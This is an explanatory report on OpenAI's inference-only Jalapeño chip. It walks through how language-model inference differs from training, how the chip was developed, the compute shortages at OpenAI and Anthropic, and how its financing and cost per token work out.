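# Why OpenAI made Jalapeño an inference-only chip

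## What OpenAI announced, and how inference differs from training

Jalapeño is the first chip OpenAI has designed for itself. It is an AI accelerator, a processor specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks, and it is built only for inference, which means running finished language models to answer requests. Training is the earlier step of making a model by adjusting its numbers on large amounts of data until it performs well. OpenAI does this on chips from Nvidia and other suppliers. Most of the chips it buys can handle both training and inference.

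OpenAI and the chip company Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño on 24 June 2026. OpenAI (2026) said the chip was designed from scratch for large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex, and was the first of several generations. Early working chips made for testing, called engineering samples, were already running one of OpenAI's coding models in the lab.

Four companies share the work. OpenAI designed the chip around what it knew of its own models and the software that serves them. Broadcom handled the implementation, turning the design into a physical layout that a factory can make, and supplies the networking chips that link many Jalapeños together. Celestica, a Canadian electronics manufacturer, contributes the circuit boards and racks. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures the chip, according to a Reuters story carried by The Standard, though OpenAI's text doesn't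 mention this. Accounts of Broadcom's role differ slightly. Axios' launch-day article, *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip*, reports that OpenAI did the core design with "some help" from Broadcom, while TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* describes joint development.

Only OpenAI will use the chips, according to the Reuters story. Some will be housed in other companies' data centers, since Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spoke of data centers "with Microsoft and other partners". Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* raised the possibility of sales to outsiders because OpenAI insisted that the chip suits all LLMs. Two months later Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's hardware work, told Axios that the company needed the chips too badly itself to imagine when it could sell any (*OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*,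 2026). By late September OpenAI had not ruled out a broader rollout later, as Roach (2026) reported in *OpenAI's custom Jalapeno AI inference ASIC is for OpenAI’s internal use*.

The plan at the launch was to put the first chips into service by the end of 2026. Tan called this phase "small prototype development", with full production ramping up in 2027 and reaching "full tilt" in the first half of 2028, according to Hertz (2026) in *Meet Jalapeño*.

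### One question, from prompt to answer

When someone asks ChatGPT why the sky is blue at noon and red at sunset, software first splits the text into tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one. The question is about a dozen tokens, but the full prompt is usually much longer because it also includes OpenAI's standing instructions and any earlier conversation. Each token becomes a list of numbers. The chip passes these lists through the model's layers, often several dozen of them, and at each layer multiplies them by large tables of numbers called weights. The weights hold what the model learned in training and stay fixed while it answers.

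The first phase is prefill. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the chip can process all its tokens together and use each weight it fetches from memory for every token. With a long prompt, the chip does so much multiplication per fetched weight that its arithmetic speed limits how fast prefill runs. Prefill ends with a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, say "Sunlight", as the first token of the answer.

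Decode produces the remaining tokens one at a time. "Sunlight" goes back in as input and passes through every layer to produce the probabilities for the next token. In the basic procedure, these passes can't run in parallel because each token depends on the ones before it. A 300-token answer therefore takes one prefill and 299 decode passes, and in each decode pass the chip reads the weights from memory again to compute a single token.

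If a hypothetical model has 100 billion weights of one byte each and the chip's memory delivers 10 terabytes per second, reading the weights once takes 10 milliseconds (100 gigabytes divided by 10,000 gigabytes per second). A lone user can therefore get at most 100 tokens per second, however fast the chip multiplies. Many current models use only part of their weights for any one token, which raises this limit but does not remove it. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) makes the same distinction between the phases, describing prefill as heavy on computation and decode as constrained more by memory bandwidth.

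Besides the weights, the chip has to reread stored data about earlier tokens. In each layer, the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To process a new token, the chip compares it with the keys of all the tokens so far, turns the results into proportions that add up to one, and mixes the values in those proportions. This is how the word "red" in the question can affect a sentence near the end of the answer. The keys and values of old tokens don't change, so the chip stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. Prefill fills the cache for the prompt, and decode adds an entry for each new token and rereads the rest.

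The stored keys and values grow quickly. If the imaginary model has 80 layers, and each layer stores 1,024 numbers for a token's key and another 1,024 for its value, at two bytes per number, every token adds about 330 kilobytes. A 10,000-token conversation takes up about 3.3 gigabytes.

Decode is affordable because ChatGPT serves many users at once. The system groups their requests into a batch, so that reading the weights once produces one token for every request. If the memory had to deliver only the weights, the bandwidth that gave one user 100 tokens per second could give fifty users a total of 5,000. But each conversation also has its own KV cache. Fifty conversations of 10,000 tokens hold about 160 gigabytes of keys and values, more than the weights, and reading everything takes about 26 milliseconds per round. The group's total drops to about 1,900 tokens per second, or 38 for each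 user. A bigger batch therefore makes each token cheaper but each user's answer slower, and long conversations reduce the saving.

### One training step

Training starts from existing text, such as the sentence "The sky is blue because air scatters blue light". The system processes many such passages in the same step.

In the forward pass, the chip runs the sentence through the layers and computes a probability for each possible next token at every position. This closely resembles prefill, because the full text is available and the chip can work on all positions together. The system then compares the predictions with the actual next tokens. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, averaged over all positions. If the model gave "blue" a probability of 0.5, that position contributes 0.69. If it gave "blue" a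 probability of 0.01, the position contributes 4.6.

The backward pass goes through the layers in reverse. For each weight, it computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. This takes roughly twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. It also uses intermediate results from the forward pass, which the system must either keep in memory or recompute.

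Last comes the weight update. In its simplest form, each weight $w$ moves a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss $L$:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the move. When thousands of chips train one model together, each typically works on its own share of the text. They have to combine their gradients before the update so that they all continue with the same weights. Then the next step begins with new text.

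Answering the question about the sky requires no backward pass or weight update. An inference chip therefore doesn't need space to store gradients, and chips serving different users don't need to synchronize new weights. A training step of this basic kind also has no equivalent of decode, which runs hundreds of short passes in sequence, each depending on the one before. Friar (2026) wrote for OpenAI in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that training, high-volume inference and always-on agents place different demands on chips, software, networks and power.

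### From the first reports to the launch

In Lorica (2026), *Inside OpenAI’s First Chip*, Ho says the project took shape when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, decided that infrastructure would set AI companies apart and looked for ways to make inference cheaper. He says they had been talking to chip start-ups before they turned to him.

- **2023:** Reuters reports that OpenAI is exploring a chip of its own.
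- **2024:** OpenAI begins hiring a design team, and design work starts in the middle of the year, by the account of Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, an article from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Reuters breaks the news of the tie-up with Broadcom the same year, as Cherney and Bajwa (2025) recall in *OpenAI taps Broadcom to build its first AI processor*.
- **13 October 2025:** OpenAI (2025) and Broadcom announce an agreement on 10 gigawatts of OpenAI-designed accelerators. Deployment is to start in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029.
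- **November 2025:** Jalapeño reaches tape-out, the point at which a finished design goes to the factory.
- **24 June 2026:** The two companies unveil the chip.

Ten gigawatts is about as much electrical power as 8 million American households use, according to Cherney and Bajwa. The figure covers the whole program, not just Jalapeño. In October 2025, the companies had signed only a term sheet (an outline of a deal) for the deployment, but the chip was only weeks away from tape-out.

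How long the design took depends on the starting point. OpenAI gives nine months "from initial design to manufacturing tape-out", while Shan and colleagues give about sixteen months from the first hiring to the same tape-out. OpenAI's August talk at Hot Chips, a yearly conference for chip designers, mostly reconciles the two. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) reports that the nine months in the talk ran from the initial RTL, the code in which engineers specify a chip's circuits in detail. Since tape-out was in November 2025, that code dates from around February 2025. The slides dated the architecture's concept to late 2024, so the nine months leave out at least some months when the team was deciding what sort of chip to build. Lorica had also heard a figure of nineteen months but gave no starting point for it.

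These are sometimes confused with another nine-month period, which Shan and colleagues count from tape-out in November 2025 to the test results of August 2026. That period covers manufacturing and testing. In the summary at the top of its announcement, OpenAI writes "design to production in nine months", which conflates tape-out with production. Tape-out comes first, and large volumes are due only in 2027.

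How the development time is counted affects the claim to a record. OpenAI believes its development cycle was the fastest ever for a high-performance chip of this class, while Broadcom (2026) writes more cautiously in its parallel release that it "may be the fastest". Designing such a chip from scratch typically takes a year and a half to two years, according to Tom's Hardware. If that norm includes work on the architecture, the fair comparison is with sixteen months rather than nine, which is quick for a new team but much less surprising.

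### The reasons given at the launch

OpenAI's own reasons were mostly about the cost and quality of its service. It put efficiency first, citing early tests in which the chip did substantially more work per watt than the best existing hardware. Brockman added that the chip would help make AI faster, more reliable and more affordable. He also argued that a company that designs more of the system itself, from the chip up to the product, can fit the parts to one another. Ho made a similar point to Axios, saying, "This gives OpenAI full stack control." In the same report, Tan said a company that wants to lead in AI "cannot, should not rely on some other third-party GPU", the general-purpose kind of AI processor that Nvidia sells. A Reuters story in The Standard described OpenAI and its rival Anthropic as struggling to get enough computing power for their newest chatbots and coding tools. It presented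 in-house chips as a way for such companies to cut costs and to have an alternative to Nvidia.

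## Measuring the shortage of computing capacity at OpenAI and Anthropic

The launch-day Reuters story in The Standard presented the shortage of computing power at OpenAI and Anthropic as fact, without giving figures. Companies raising money have a motive to describe demand as limitless, so their treatment of paying customers is better evidence than their statements. An analyst interviewed for Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* said a lab that runs out of capacity can limit usage, delay new customers, or buy scarcer and possibly more expensive computing elsewhere. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic was both limiting usage and buying expensive capacity.

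### Rationing at Anthropic

Anthropic makes the Claude models and Claude Code, a coding agent (a model that carries out programming work in many steps). It caps subscribers' use of Claude Code in any five-hour window, and until May 2026 it tightened the caps on its Pro and Max plans at peak hours. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) attributed these "aggressive rate caps", and a shift toward charging by use, to the company's trouble meeting developers' needs.

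On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data center in Memphis. The deal gave it more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs within the month. The same day, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage caps on most paid plans, ended peak-hour reductions and raised limits for developers using its Opus models in their own software. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on stage that the deal was meant to raise limits for Pro and Max subscribers, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). Anthropic loosened the caps as soon as it had secured more chips, so a chip shortage is the most likely reason it had imposed them.

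Anthropic's rent also suggests a shortage. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to PitchBook (2026). That is $15 billion a year for about 0.3 gigawatts. In August 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the cost of a gigawatt of AI data center at $50 billion to $60 billion, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). At that rate, 0.3 gigawatts would cost $15 billion to $18 billion to build and equip, which is about what Anthropic pays each year. The rent presumably includes electricity and upkeep, but it is still high enough to suggest that Anthropic needed the capacity quickly.

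Part of the shortage came from how Anthropic divided its computing capacity between customers and research. In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The article covers the prospectus that Anthropic published in October for its planned sale of shares. If a dollar buys the same capacity in both uses, Anthropic could have raised serving capacity by about 40 percent by shifting a tenth of its research budget to customers, but it kept the caps and left the research budget intact.

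Use of Anthropic's products was growing very fast. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) puts the company's revenue in the first three quarters of 2026 at $4.7 billion, $11.6 billion and $16.8 billion. Its computing grew more slowly than its revenue. First-half revenue was fourteen times that of a year earlier, but the cost of serving customers was only 2.35 times as high. Higher prices and more efficient software could both explain part of the gap.

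Anthropic's growth slowed to 45 percent in the third quarter. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) suggests that the causes were a cool reception for some Claude models, a strong new model from OpenAI and perhaps a seasonal lull. It doesn't list a lack of chips as a cause, so capacity may no longer have been Anthropic's main constraint by late summer.

Anthropic has nevertheless bought capacity as if the shortage will last. Kahn counts at least $475 billion in commitments to cloud providers, and up to $750 billion including chip leases. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a figure in between, and Mowshowitz rounds the total to $800 billion and still thinks Anthropic will need more. Anthropic must pay much of this money even if its customers use little of the capacity, and many of them can leave at short notice. If demand is lower than expected,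 Anthropic will have too much capacity.

Anthropic is also following OpenAI into chip design. Reuters reported in April that it was considering making its own chip, and in August the company confirmed that it was looking to build an in-house design effort, according to Axios. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* suggests that it has since discussed production.

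### The evidence for OpenAI

OpenAI's shortage is harder to document, because the evidence is mainly executives' statements and orders for capacity. In August Richard Ho told Axios, "We're going to need a lot of compute", and named Jalapeño, Nvidia, AMD and the chip maker Cerebras as parts of the supply. Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* (2026) said that a mismatch of supply and demand was holding back AI tools in general, but that OpenAI had gathered more computing capacity than Anthropic. OpenAI also has a huge free product to run, and the AI Fire newsletter *OpenAI’s Secret $18B 'Jalapeno' Gamble* put its weekly users at 920 million in May.

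The most specific claim comes from Shan and colleagues, who write that data-center power, rather than budget or floor space, currently limits OpenAI. OpenAI invited them into its labs, so this is probably close to the company's own view.

OpenAI signed a letter of intent with Nvidia for at least 10 gigawatts of systems (OpenAI, 2025), and three weeks later it reached an agreement with Broadcom for another 10. The Decoder's *OpenAI grabs ten gigawatts from Broadcom as it races to out-compute everyone* mentions a 6-gigawatt deal with AMD between the two. The table compares these deals with those Anthropic listed in May 2026.

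| Lab | Partner | Size | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | SpaceX | over 300 megawatts | from May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Amazon | up to 5 gigawatts | nearly 1 gigawatt by end of 2026 |
| Anthropic | Google and Broadcom | 5 gigawatts | from 2027 |
| Anthropic | Microsoft and Nvidia | $30 billion of cloud capacity | not stated |
| Anthropic | Fluidstack | $50 billion of US infrastructure | not stated |
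| OpenAI | Nvidia | at least 10 gigawatts | first gigawatt in second half of 2026 |
| OpenAI | AMD | 6 gigawatts | over several years |
| OpenAI | Broadcom (own chips) | 10 gigawatts | second half of 2026 to end of 2029 |

OpenAI's three deals total 26 gigawatts. It plans to have 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its Custom Jalapeno Chips*. These orders are weak evidence of a shortage in 2026 because they reflect what OpenAI expects to need years from now, and it could be overestimating. The case for a shortage at OpenAI in 2026 rests instead on Ho, on Shan and colleagues, and on OpenAI wanting every Jalapeño for itself.

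### Why coding agents use so many tokens

Coding agents can push up demand much faster than the number of users grows. The earlier question about the color of the sky takes one request, with a 2,000-token prompt, including OpenAI's standing instructions, and a 300-token answer. When a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug, the agent searches the code, opens files, makes a change, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again. Each step is a new request to the model, and its result is added to the text the model has to process at the next step.

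Suppose the task starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code and takes 50 steps. At each step the model writes 500 tokens, and each step except the last returns 1,500 tokens of file contents or test results. The model then writes 25,000 tokens, more than 80 times as many as in the chat. It also has to prefill 83,500 tokens, about 42 times as many as the chat required. The prefill figure assumes that the system keeps the KV cache between steps. Otherwise, it would have to process the entire history at every step, or 2.95 million tokens over the task.

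By the end of the task, the context is 108,500 tokens long. In the imaginary model that stores 330 kilobytes per token, the KV cache for this task takes about 36 gigabytes. A chip's memory can hold far fewer such tasks than chats, so fewer requests share each reading of the weights.

An agent also goes straight on to its next step, whereas a person stops to read an answer before asking the next question, and one programmer can run several agents at once. A flat monthly fee that covers a few chats a day can't cover this much use, which helps explain why Anthropic capped Claude Code and moved toward charging by use. Business customers who pay by consumption brought in $13.1 billion, or about 80 percent, of Anthropic's first-half revenue, according to Kahn.

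### Does a shortage call for an inference chip?

Any additional chip relieves a shortage, including one that can also train. The case for an inference chip in particular depends on what is scarce. The number of tokens per second that OpenAI can serve, $T$, can't exceed the smallest of three quantities:

$$T \le \min\left(P\,e,\;\; N\,r,\;\; \frac{B}{c}\right)$$

Here $P$ is the available power in watts, and $e$ is the number of tokens the chips produce per joule. $N$ is the number of chips OpenAI can obtain, and $r$ is the number of tokens each chip produces per second. $B$ is the money OpenAI can spend per second, and $c$ is the full cost of a token.

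If power is the limit, OpenAI can serve more people only by raising $e$, and a chip without the extra demands of training is a sensible way to do that. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU* cites a claim that Jalapeño delivers up to 1.9 times the throughput per kilowatt of Nvidia's chip. At that upper figure, 300 megawatts of Jalapeños would match the throughput of 570 megawatts of the Nvidia chips, giving OpenAI the equivalent of 270 more megawatts without waiting for a power line.

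A data center's grid connection, cooling and backup supply limit its power, and Shan and colleagues explain that extending the grid repeatedly takes longer than making chips or putting up buildings. Speaking for Nvidia at a trade show in 2026, Huang also treated power as the limit, saying that with one gigawatt "throughput per watt is revenue". Operators can avoid the wait for the grid by putting gas turbines on the site, as xAI did at Colossus 2, the successor to the data center that Anthropic rents. A company's shortage of power therefore depends partly on how much it can spend or how long it is willing to wait.

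If chips are the limit, the argument for Jalapeño is weaker, because the wafers and memory that go into it can't go into GPUs. TSMC makes both Jalapeño and Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs on its N3P process. Both also use HBM4, the latest generation of high-bandwidth memory, which is fast, scarce and mounted beside an AI chip's processor. Broadcom buys memory from SK Hynix and Samsung, and Tan told Reuters that surging demand for memory was holding down the profit margin on custom chips.

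OpenAI's supply could still grow. Broadcom presumably has its own orders with TSMC and the memory makers, so Jalapeño gives OpenAI a share of production that Nvidia doesn't control. But OpenAI has to share Broadcom with Anthropic. Broadcom expects demand of 5 gigawatts from Anthropic in 2027 and 10 gigawatts in 2028, according to 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm. That is likely to be far more than OpenAI gets, at least in 2027. If Samsung does make Anthropic's own chip, Anthropic will also be able to get chips without relying on TSMC's factories, which OpenAI can't do with Jalapeño.

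Shan and colleagues also give peak speeds for single Jalapeño and Rubin dies, which are similar in size. In their low-precision formats, the Jalapeño die reaches 13.4 quadrillion operations per second and the Rubin die reaches 17.5 quadrillion, so a given area of wafer provides roughly a quarter less peak arithmetic if it is used for Jalapeño. But Jalapeño is rated at 700 watts, against 900 to 1,150 for each Rubin die. The decode stage of inference depends more on memory than on arithmetic, but the trade-off suits a company short of power better than one short of wafers.

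OpenAI planned for a second supplier from the start. When it announced the Broadcom deal, Reuters, carried by RTÉ, linked custom chips to the limited supply of Nvidia's processors. Reuters also cautioned that Microsoft's and Meta's own chips had faced delays or performed disappointingly. OpenAI didn't have to take that risk just to get a second supplier, because it could buy more from AMD and already does business with Cerebras and Google.

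Jalapeño could also free GPUs for training by taking over the serving they do now. The benefit depends on how a lab divides its computing capacity between serving and research. If a lab divided it as Anthropic does, moving all serving to other chips would increase the capacity available for research by only about a quarter. OpenAI may gain more, because it has so many ChatGPT users that it may use a larger share of its capacity for serving.

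GPUs are easier to switch between training and inference. Elon Musk said he could lease the Colossus 1 cluster to Anthropic because his own company had moved its training to Colossus 2, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. Anthropic was soon using Colossus 1 to serve its customers. OpenAI couldn't switch Jalapeños from inference to training. That hardly matters while OpenAI has more requests than it can serve, but it would if demand fell and the company wanted to use idle chips to train a new model.

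### How much relief, and when

Jalapeño can do almost nothing to relieve the 2026 shortage. In August, OpenAI expected only a limited number of systems before the end of the year, according to Axios. Shan and colleagues write that OpenAI is gathering reliability data with data-center partners through January, that its next goal is 100 megawatts, and that most of the output planned for 2027 will come at the end of the year. Faisal, writing on 2 December, also says large shipments will start only in late 2027 and mentions no system already serving users.

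The first large site for Jalapeño chips may be in Texas. OpenAI is in talks to lease a data center from SB Energy, which is majority-owned by OpenAI's investor SoftBank, and to install about 300 megawatts of the chips there, according to The Information's *OpenAI in Talks to Put Its ‘Jalapeño’ AI Chips in SB Energy*. Faisal says the data center is on a 1.2-gigawatt site near Austin, where SB Energy plans one building of about 300 megawatts and another of 450. Other sites for the chip are also under discussion. Reuters repeated the news of the talks in *OpenAI eyes SB Energy data center for 'Jalapeno' AI chips* (2026) but, according to Faisal, couldn't immediately confirm it.

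The number of chips this would power follows from the design of the racks. Shan and colleagues describe a system of two racks side by side, one holding 128 Jalapeños and the other the ordinary processors that direct them. The pair draws about 160 kilowatts, which is 1.25 kilowatts per chip:

$$\frac{300{,}000\ \text{kW}}{1.25\ \text{kW per chip}} = 240{,}000\ \text{chips}$$

That makes 1,875 two-rack systems. The chip's 700-watt rating accounts for a little over half of the 1.25 kilowatts per chip, and the host processors, network and other parts use the rest. Cooling and other overhead need additional power. If this overhead used a fifth as much power as the racks, and the 300 megawatts had to cover both, 250 megawatts would reach the racks and the site would hold 200,000 chips. The 100-megawatt goal corresponds to 80,000 chips before overhead.

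The site would have about the same power and number of chips as Colossus 1, which gave Anthropic enough capacity to double its caps. The site would provide 1 percent of the capacity OpenAI wants by 2030.

Reaching the full 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029 would substantially ease the shortage, but the schedule is demanding. Even if OpenAI had a whole gigawatt running by the end of 2027, which looks optimistic given the late ramp, it would have to add the other nine in 24 months. That is 375 megawatts a month, more than the capacity of the smaller Texas building. Later generations of the chip will make up part of the total, and a delay in any of them could cause OpenAI to miss the 2029 date.

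### Paying for the first gigawatts

OpenAI announced the Broadcom program in October 2025 without explaining how it would pay for it, and a spokesperson gave Fortune (2025) no answer on this point. Fortune estimated that the chips alone for a gigawatt of AI capacity cost about $35 billion. At that rate, the chips for 10 gigawatts would cost $350 billion.

The following spring, Anissa Gardizy of The Information reported that the two companies still hadn't worked out how OpenAI would pay. According to the newsletter AI Fire, the first phase covered 1.3 gigawatts and cost $18 billion. Broadcom was willing to finance it only if Microsoft agreed to buy 40 percent of the first chips, and Microsoft hadn't signed. Tech Jack Solutions repeats the numbers but describes the $18 billion as an upfront commitment that Broadcom wanted, and it cautions that the numbers come from a single secondary outlet.

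If the numbers are right, the first phase costs about $14 billion per gigawatt, or about $17,000 per chip at 1.25 kilowatts each. That is two-fifths of Fortune's estimate for chips in general, so either Jalapeño is much cheaper than other chips or the $18 billion pays for only part of the equipment.

According to AI Fire, Microsoft held back because it wanted data centers that can run any hardware, while OpenAI wanted some built only for Jalapeño. If OpenAI stopped paying, the owner of a data center full of GPUs could rent them to someone else. Only OpenAI uses Jalapeño, so a lender would have few ways to recover its money, and it is understandable that Broadcom asked for a second buyer.

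The standoff with Microsoft has had no public outcome, but by October Broadcom was looking for the money elsewhere. It was arranging more than $50 billion for OpenAI's custom chips and had approached the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, according to *博通尋求500億美元融資 為OpenAI訂購晶片提供支持*, the Hong Kong Economic Journal's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The talks were at an early stage, and the deal could close by the end of the year. The sum is nearly three times the cost given for the first phase, but it might cover several gigawatts.

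The buildings also need financing. Faisal reports that SB Energy is discussing loans of several billion dollars for the Texas site at interest rates in the high teens, though it hasn't agreed on a final rate. At 18 percent, every billion dollars borrowed costs $180 million a year in interest. SB Energy would presumably pass this cost on in the rent, and OpenAI would lose part of what it hopes to save with a cheaper chip.

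All this is hard to reconcile with the claim that power, not budget, limits OpenAI. Faisal, citing The Information, writes that the company is on course to burn about $45 billion in cash this year. Power may well be the tighter limit inside the data centers it already has, but it depends on other companies' credit to open new ones. Nvidia has so far been a more reliable partner for this than Broadcom. Nvidia owns a stake in SB Energy and has agreed to back OpenAI's lease at another of its sites, in southern Ohio, with up to $105 billion of credit support. Broadcom considered similar support in Texas, but it is unclear whether it is still involved.

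## Setting the targets for cost and speed

OpenAI pays for a training run once but pays for inference with every request. Suppose a training run costs $1 billion and serving costs 50 cents per million tokens. If the model processes 100 trillion tokens in its lifetime, training adds $10 to the cost of each million tokens, and serving costs $50 million in total. With a hundred times as much use, training adds only 10 cents per million tokens, but serving costs $5 billion. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so OpenAI has good reason to reduce the cost of serving each token.

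OpenAI has to pay for training again with each new model, and models don't last long. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026), an analysis from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that OpenAI took in $6 billion during the four months of 2025 when GPT-5 was its main model. It spent about $4 billion of that on inference, which left $2 billion. But in the four months before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI had spent around $5 billion on research and development. Halving the cost of inference would have left about $4 billion, which is still less than that.

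### What OpenAI spends on inference

The most reliable figures come from audited accounts that a journalist obtained and the Financial Times verified. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports that OpenAI's cost of revenue, the cost of delivering its products, rose from $2.65 billion in 2024 to $7.5 billion in 2025. TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* attributes the increase to inference, which is the most likely explanation. Research and development cost far more, at $19.18 billion.

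Direct estimates of inference spending in 2025 are somewhat higher than $7.5 billion. The research firm Sacra estimates $8.4 billion, and Sevilla and colleagues calculate $8.8 billion. The gap probably comes from free ChatGPT users. Sevilla and colleagues cite reporting that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion serving paying users, and they infer that it spent about another $4 billion on free users. They suspect that OpenAI counts some of that free use as marketing, which fits the rise in its audited sales and marketing costs from $1.11 billion to $5.73 billion.

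Free users also explain why two very different profit margins were reported for 2025. The Decoder reports that the adjusted gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of delivering the product, fell from 40 percent to 33 percent that year, against a target of 46 percent. Fortune (2025) reports a "compute margin" of 70 percent in October, up from 52 percent at the end of 2024, but this measure leaves out free users. With $13.1 billion in revenue, subtracting $8.8 billion for all inference leaves a margin of 33 percent. Subtracting only the $4.5 billion for paying users leaves 66 percent, which is close to Fortune's figure.

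| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $3.7 billion | $13.07 billion | $22.4 billion (first three quarters) |
| Inference spending, all users | $2.4 billion | $8.4–8.8 billion | $14.1 billion (projected) |
| Adjusted gross margin | 40% | 33% | 39% (first quarter) |
| Compute margin, paying users only | 52% (end of year) | 70% (October) | – |

TechSpot reports that about 50 million of OpenAI's more than 900 million weekly users are paying subscribers. Serving each free user thus cost OpenAI less than $5 in 2025. Free users pay no subscription, and advertising was bringing in only about $1 billion a year by August 2026, according to Sacra. Each dollar OpenAI saves on inference for free users reduces its loss on them by a dollar.

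The Decoder also attributes OpenAI's poor margin in 2025 to demand that exceeded the company's forecasts, which forced it to buy expensive computing capacity at short notice. A chip of its own could help OpenAI avoid such purchases even if it were no cheaper than Nvidia's, as long as the supply was reliable.

The margin has since recovered somewhat, to 39 percent in the first quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*. Revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that "aggressive price cuts" were among the causes. Lower prices attract customers, but they reduce the margin unless the cost per token falls too.

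Cheaper inference alone would not make OpenAI profitable. Its adjusted operating loss in the first quarter was 122 percent of revenue, or about $7 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI burned through $1.22 per dollar earned*. Dina gives losses of $10.1 billion and $10.9 billion for the next two quarters, for a nine-month total of about $28 billion. Halving the projected inference bill for all of 2026 would save $7 billion, a quarter of that nine-month loss. Training is the larger expense, and an inference chip would not make it cheaper. The Decoder reports that OpenAI planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026 and around $65 billion in 2027.

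### What OpenAI said about cost

At the launch in June, OpenAI said lower costs could reach users through, for example, an API product that is cheaper to build. (Developers use the API to call OpenAI's models from their own software.) Richard Ho told Axios that OpenAI had to deliver computing cost-effectively to bring the benefits of AI to everyone. In August, OpenAI added that it wanted useful work and revenue to grow faster than the cost of serving them, which amounts to a rising gross margin. None of these statements includes a target price per token or a percentage saving, so there is no published figure for judging the chip's success.

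In her essay of 25 August, Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, wrote that Jalapeño gives the company more control over the cost of serving its models, and presented it as one option among many. OpenAI uses premium systems where capability matters most and cheaper ones where volume matters more. Friar argued that keeping "credible choice" among suppliers lets OpenAI send work to whichever system performs best per dollar and "maintain pricing discipline". In other words, OpenAI expects to get better prices from Nvidia and others because it could move some of its inference elsewhere. Analysts at TechInsights also expect lower inference costs and more leverage in negotiations. They think OpenAI will use Jalapeño for new or heavily used models where the savings are clear, and leave existing services on their current hardware.

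Friar invokes the Jevons paradox, that people may use more of a resource in total once it is used more efficiently, and doesn't promise a smaller total bill. If the cost of a token fell by 40 percent and people then used twice as many tokens, OpenAI would spend 20 percent more on inference. That would help the company if customers paid for the extra use, but hurt it if most of the extra use came from free users. OpenAI would also need more data centers.

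### From efficiency to cost per token

The cost of a token depends on the yearly cost of the equipment and on how many tokens it serves:

$$c = \frac{H + E + O}{N}$$

Here $H$ is the yearly hardware cost (the purchase price spread over the years of use), $E$ is the yearly electricity bill, $O$ is the yearly operating cost (such as buildings, repairs and staff), and $N$ is the number of tokens served in the year.

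A chip that does more work per watt might seem attractive mainly because it lowers $E$. OpenAI's measurements with DeepSeek R1, a freely downloadable Chinese model, show how small that effect is. At peak throughput, Jalapeño processed 19,641 tokens per second for each kilowatt, and Nvidia's GB300 processed 11,781. Dividing a million tokens by each rate gives 51 seconds and 85 seconds, and running one kilowatt for that long uses:

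$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{19{,}641 \times 3{,}600} \approx 0.014\ \text{kWh} \qquad\qquad \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{11{,}781 \times 3{,}600} \approx 0.024\ \text{kWh}$$

At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a million tokens costs about 0.11 cents on Jalapeño and 0.19 cents on the GB300. These counts include prompt tokens, which outnumbered generated tokens by about eight to one. If all the electricity is attributed to the generated tokens, the electricity for a million of them still costs only 1 cent on Jalapeño and 1.7 cents on the GB300.

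The figures count only the chips' rated power, 700 watts for Jalapeño and 1,400 for the GB300. A complete Jalapeño system draws 1.25 kilowatts per chip, which raises the electricity for a million tokens to 0.025 kilowatt-hours, or 0.2 cents. However, OpenAI measured no more than 550 watts of sustained power per Jalapeño in these tests, less than the chip's rating.

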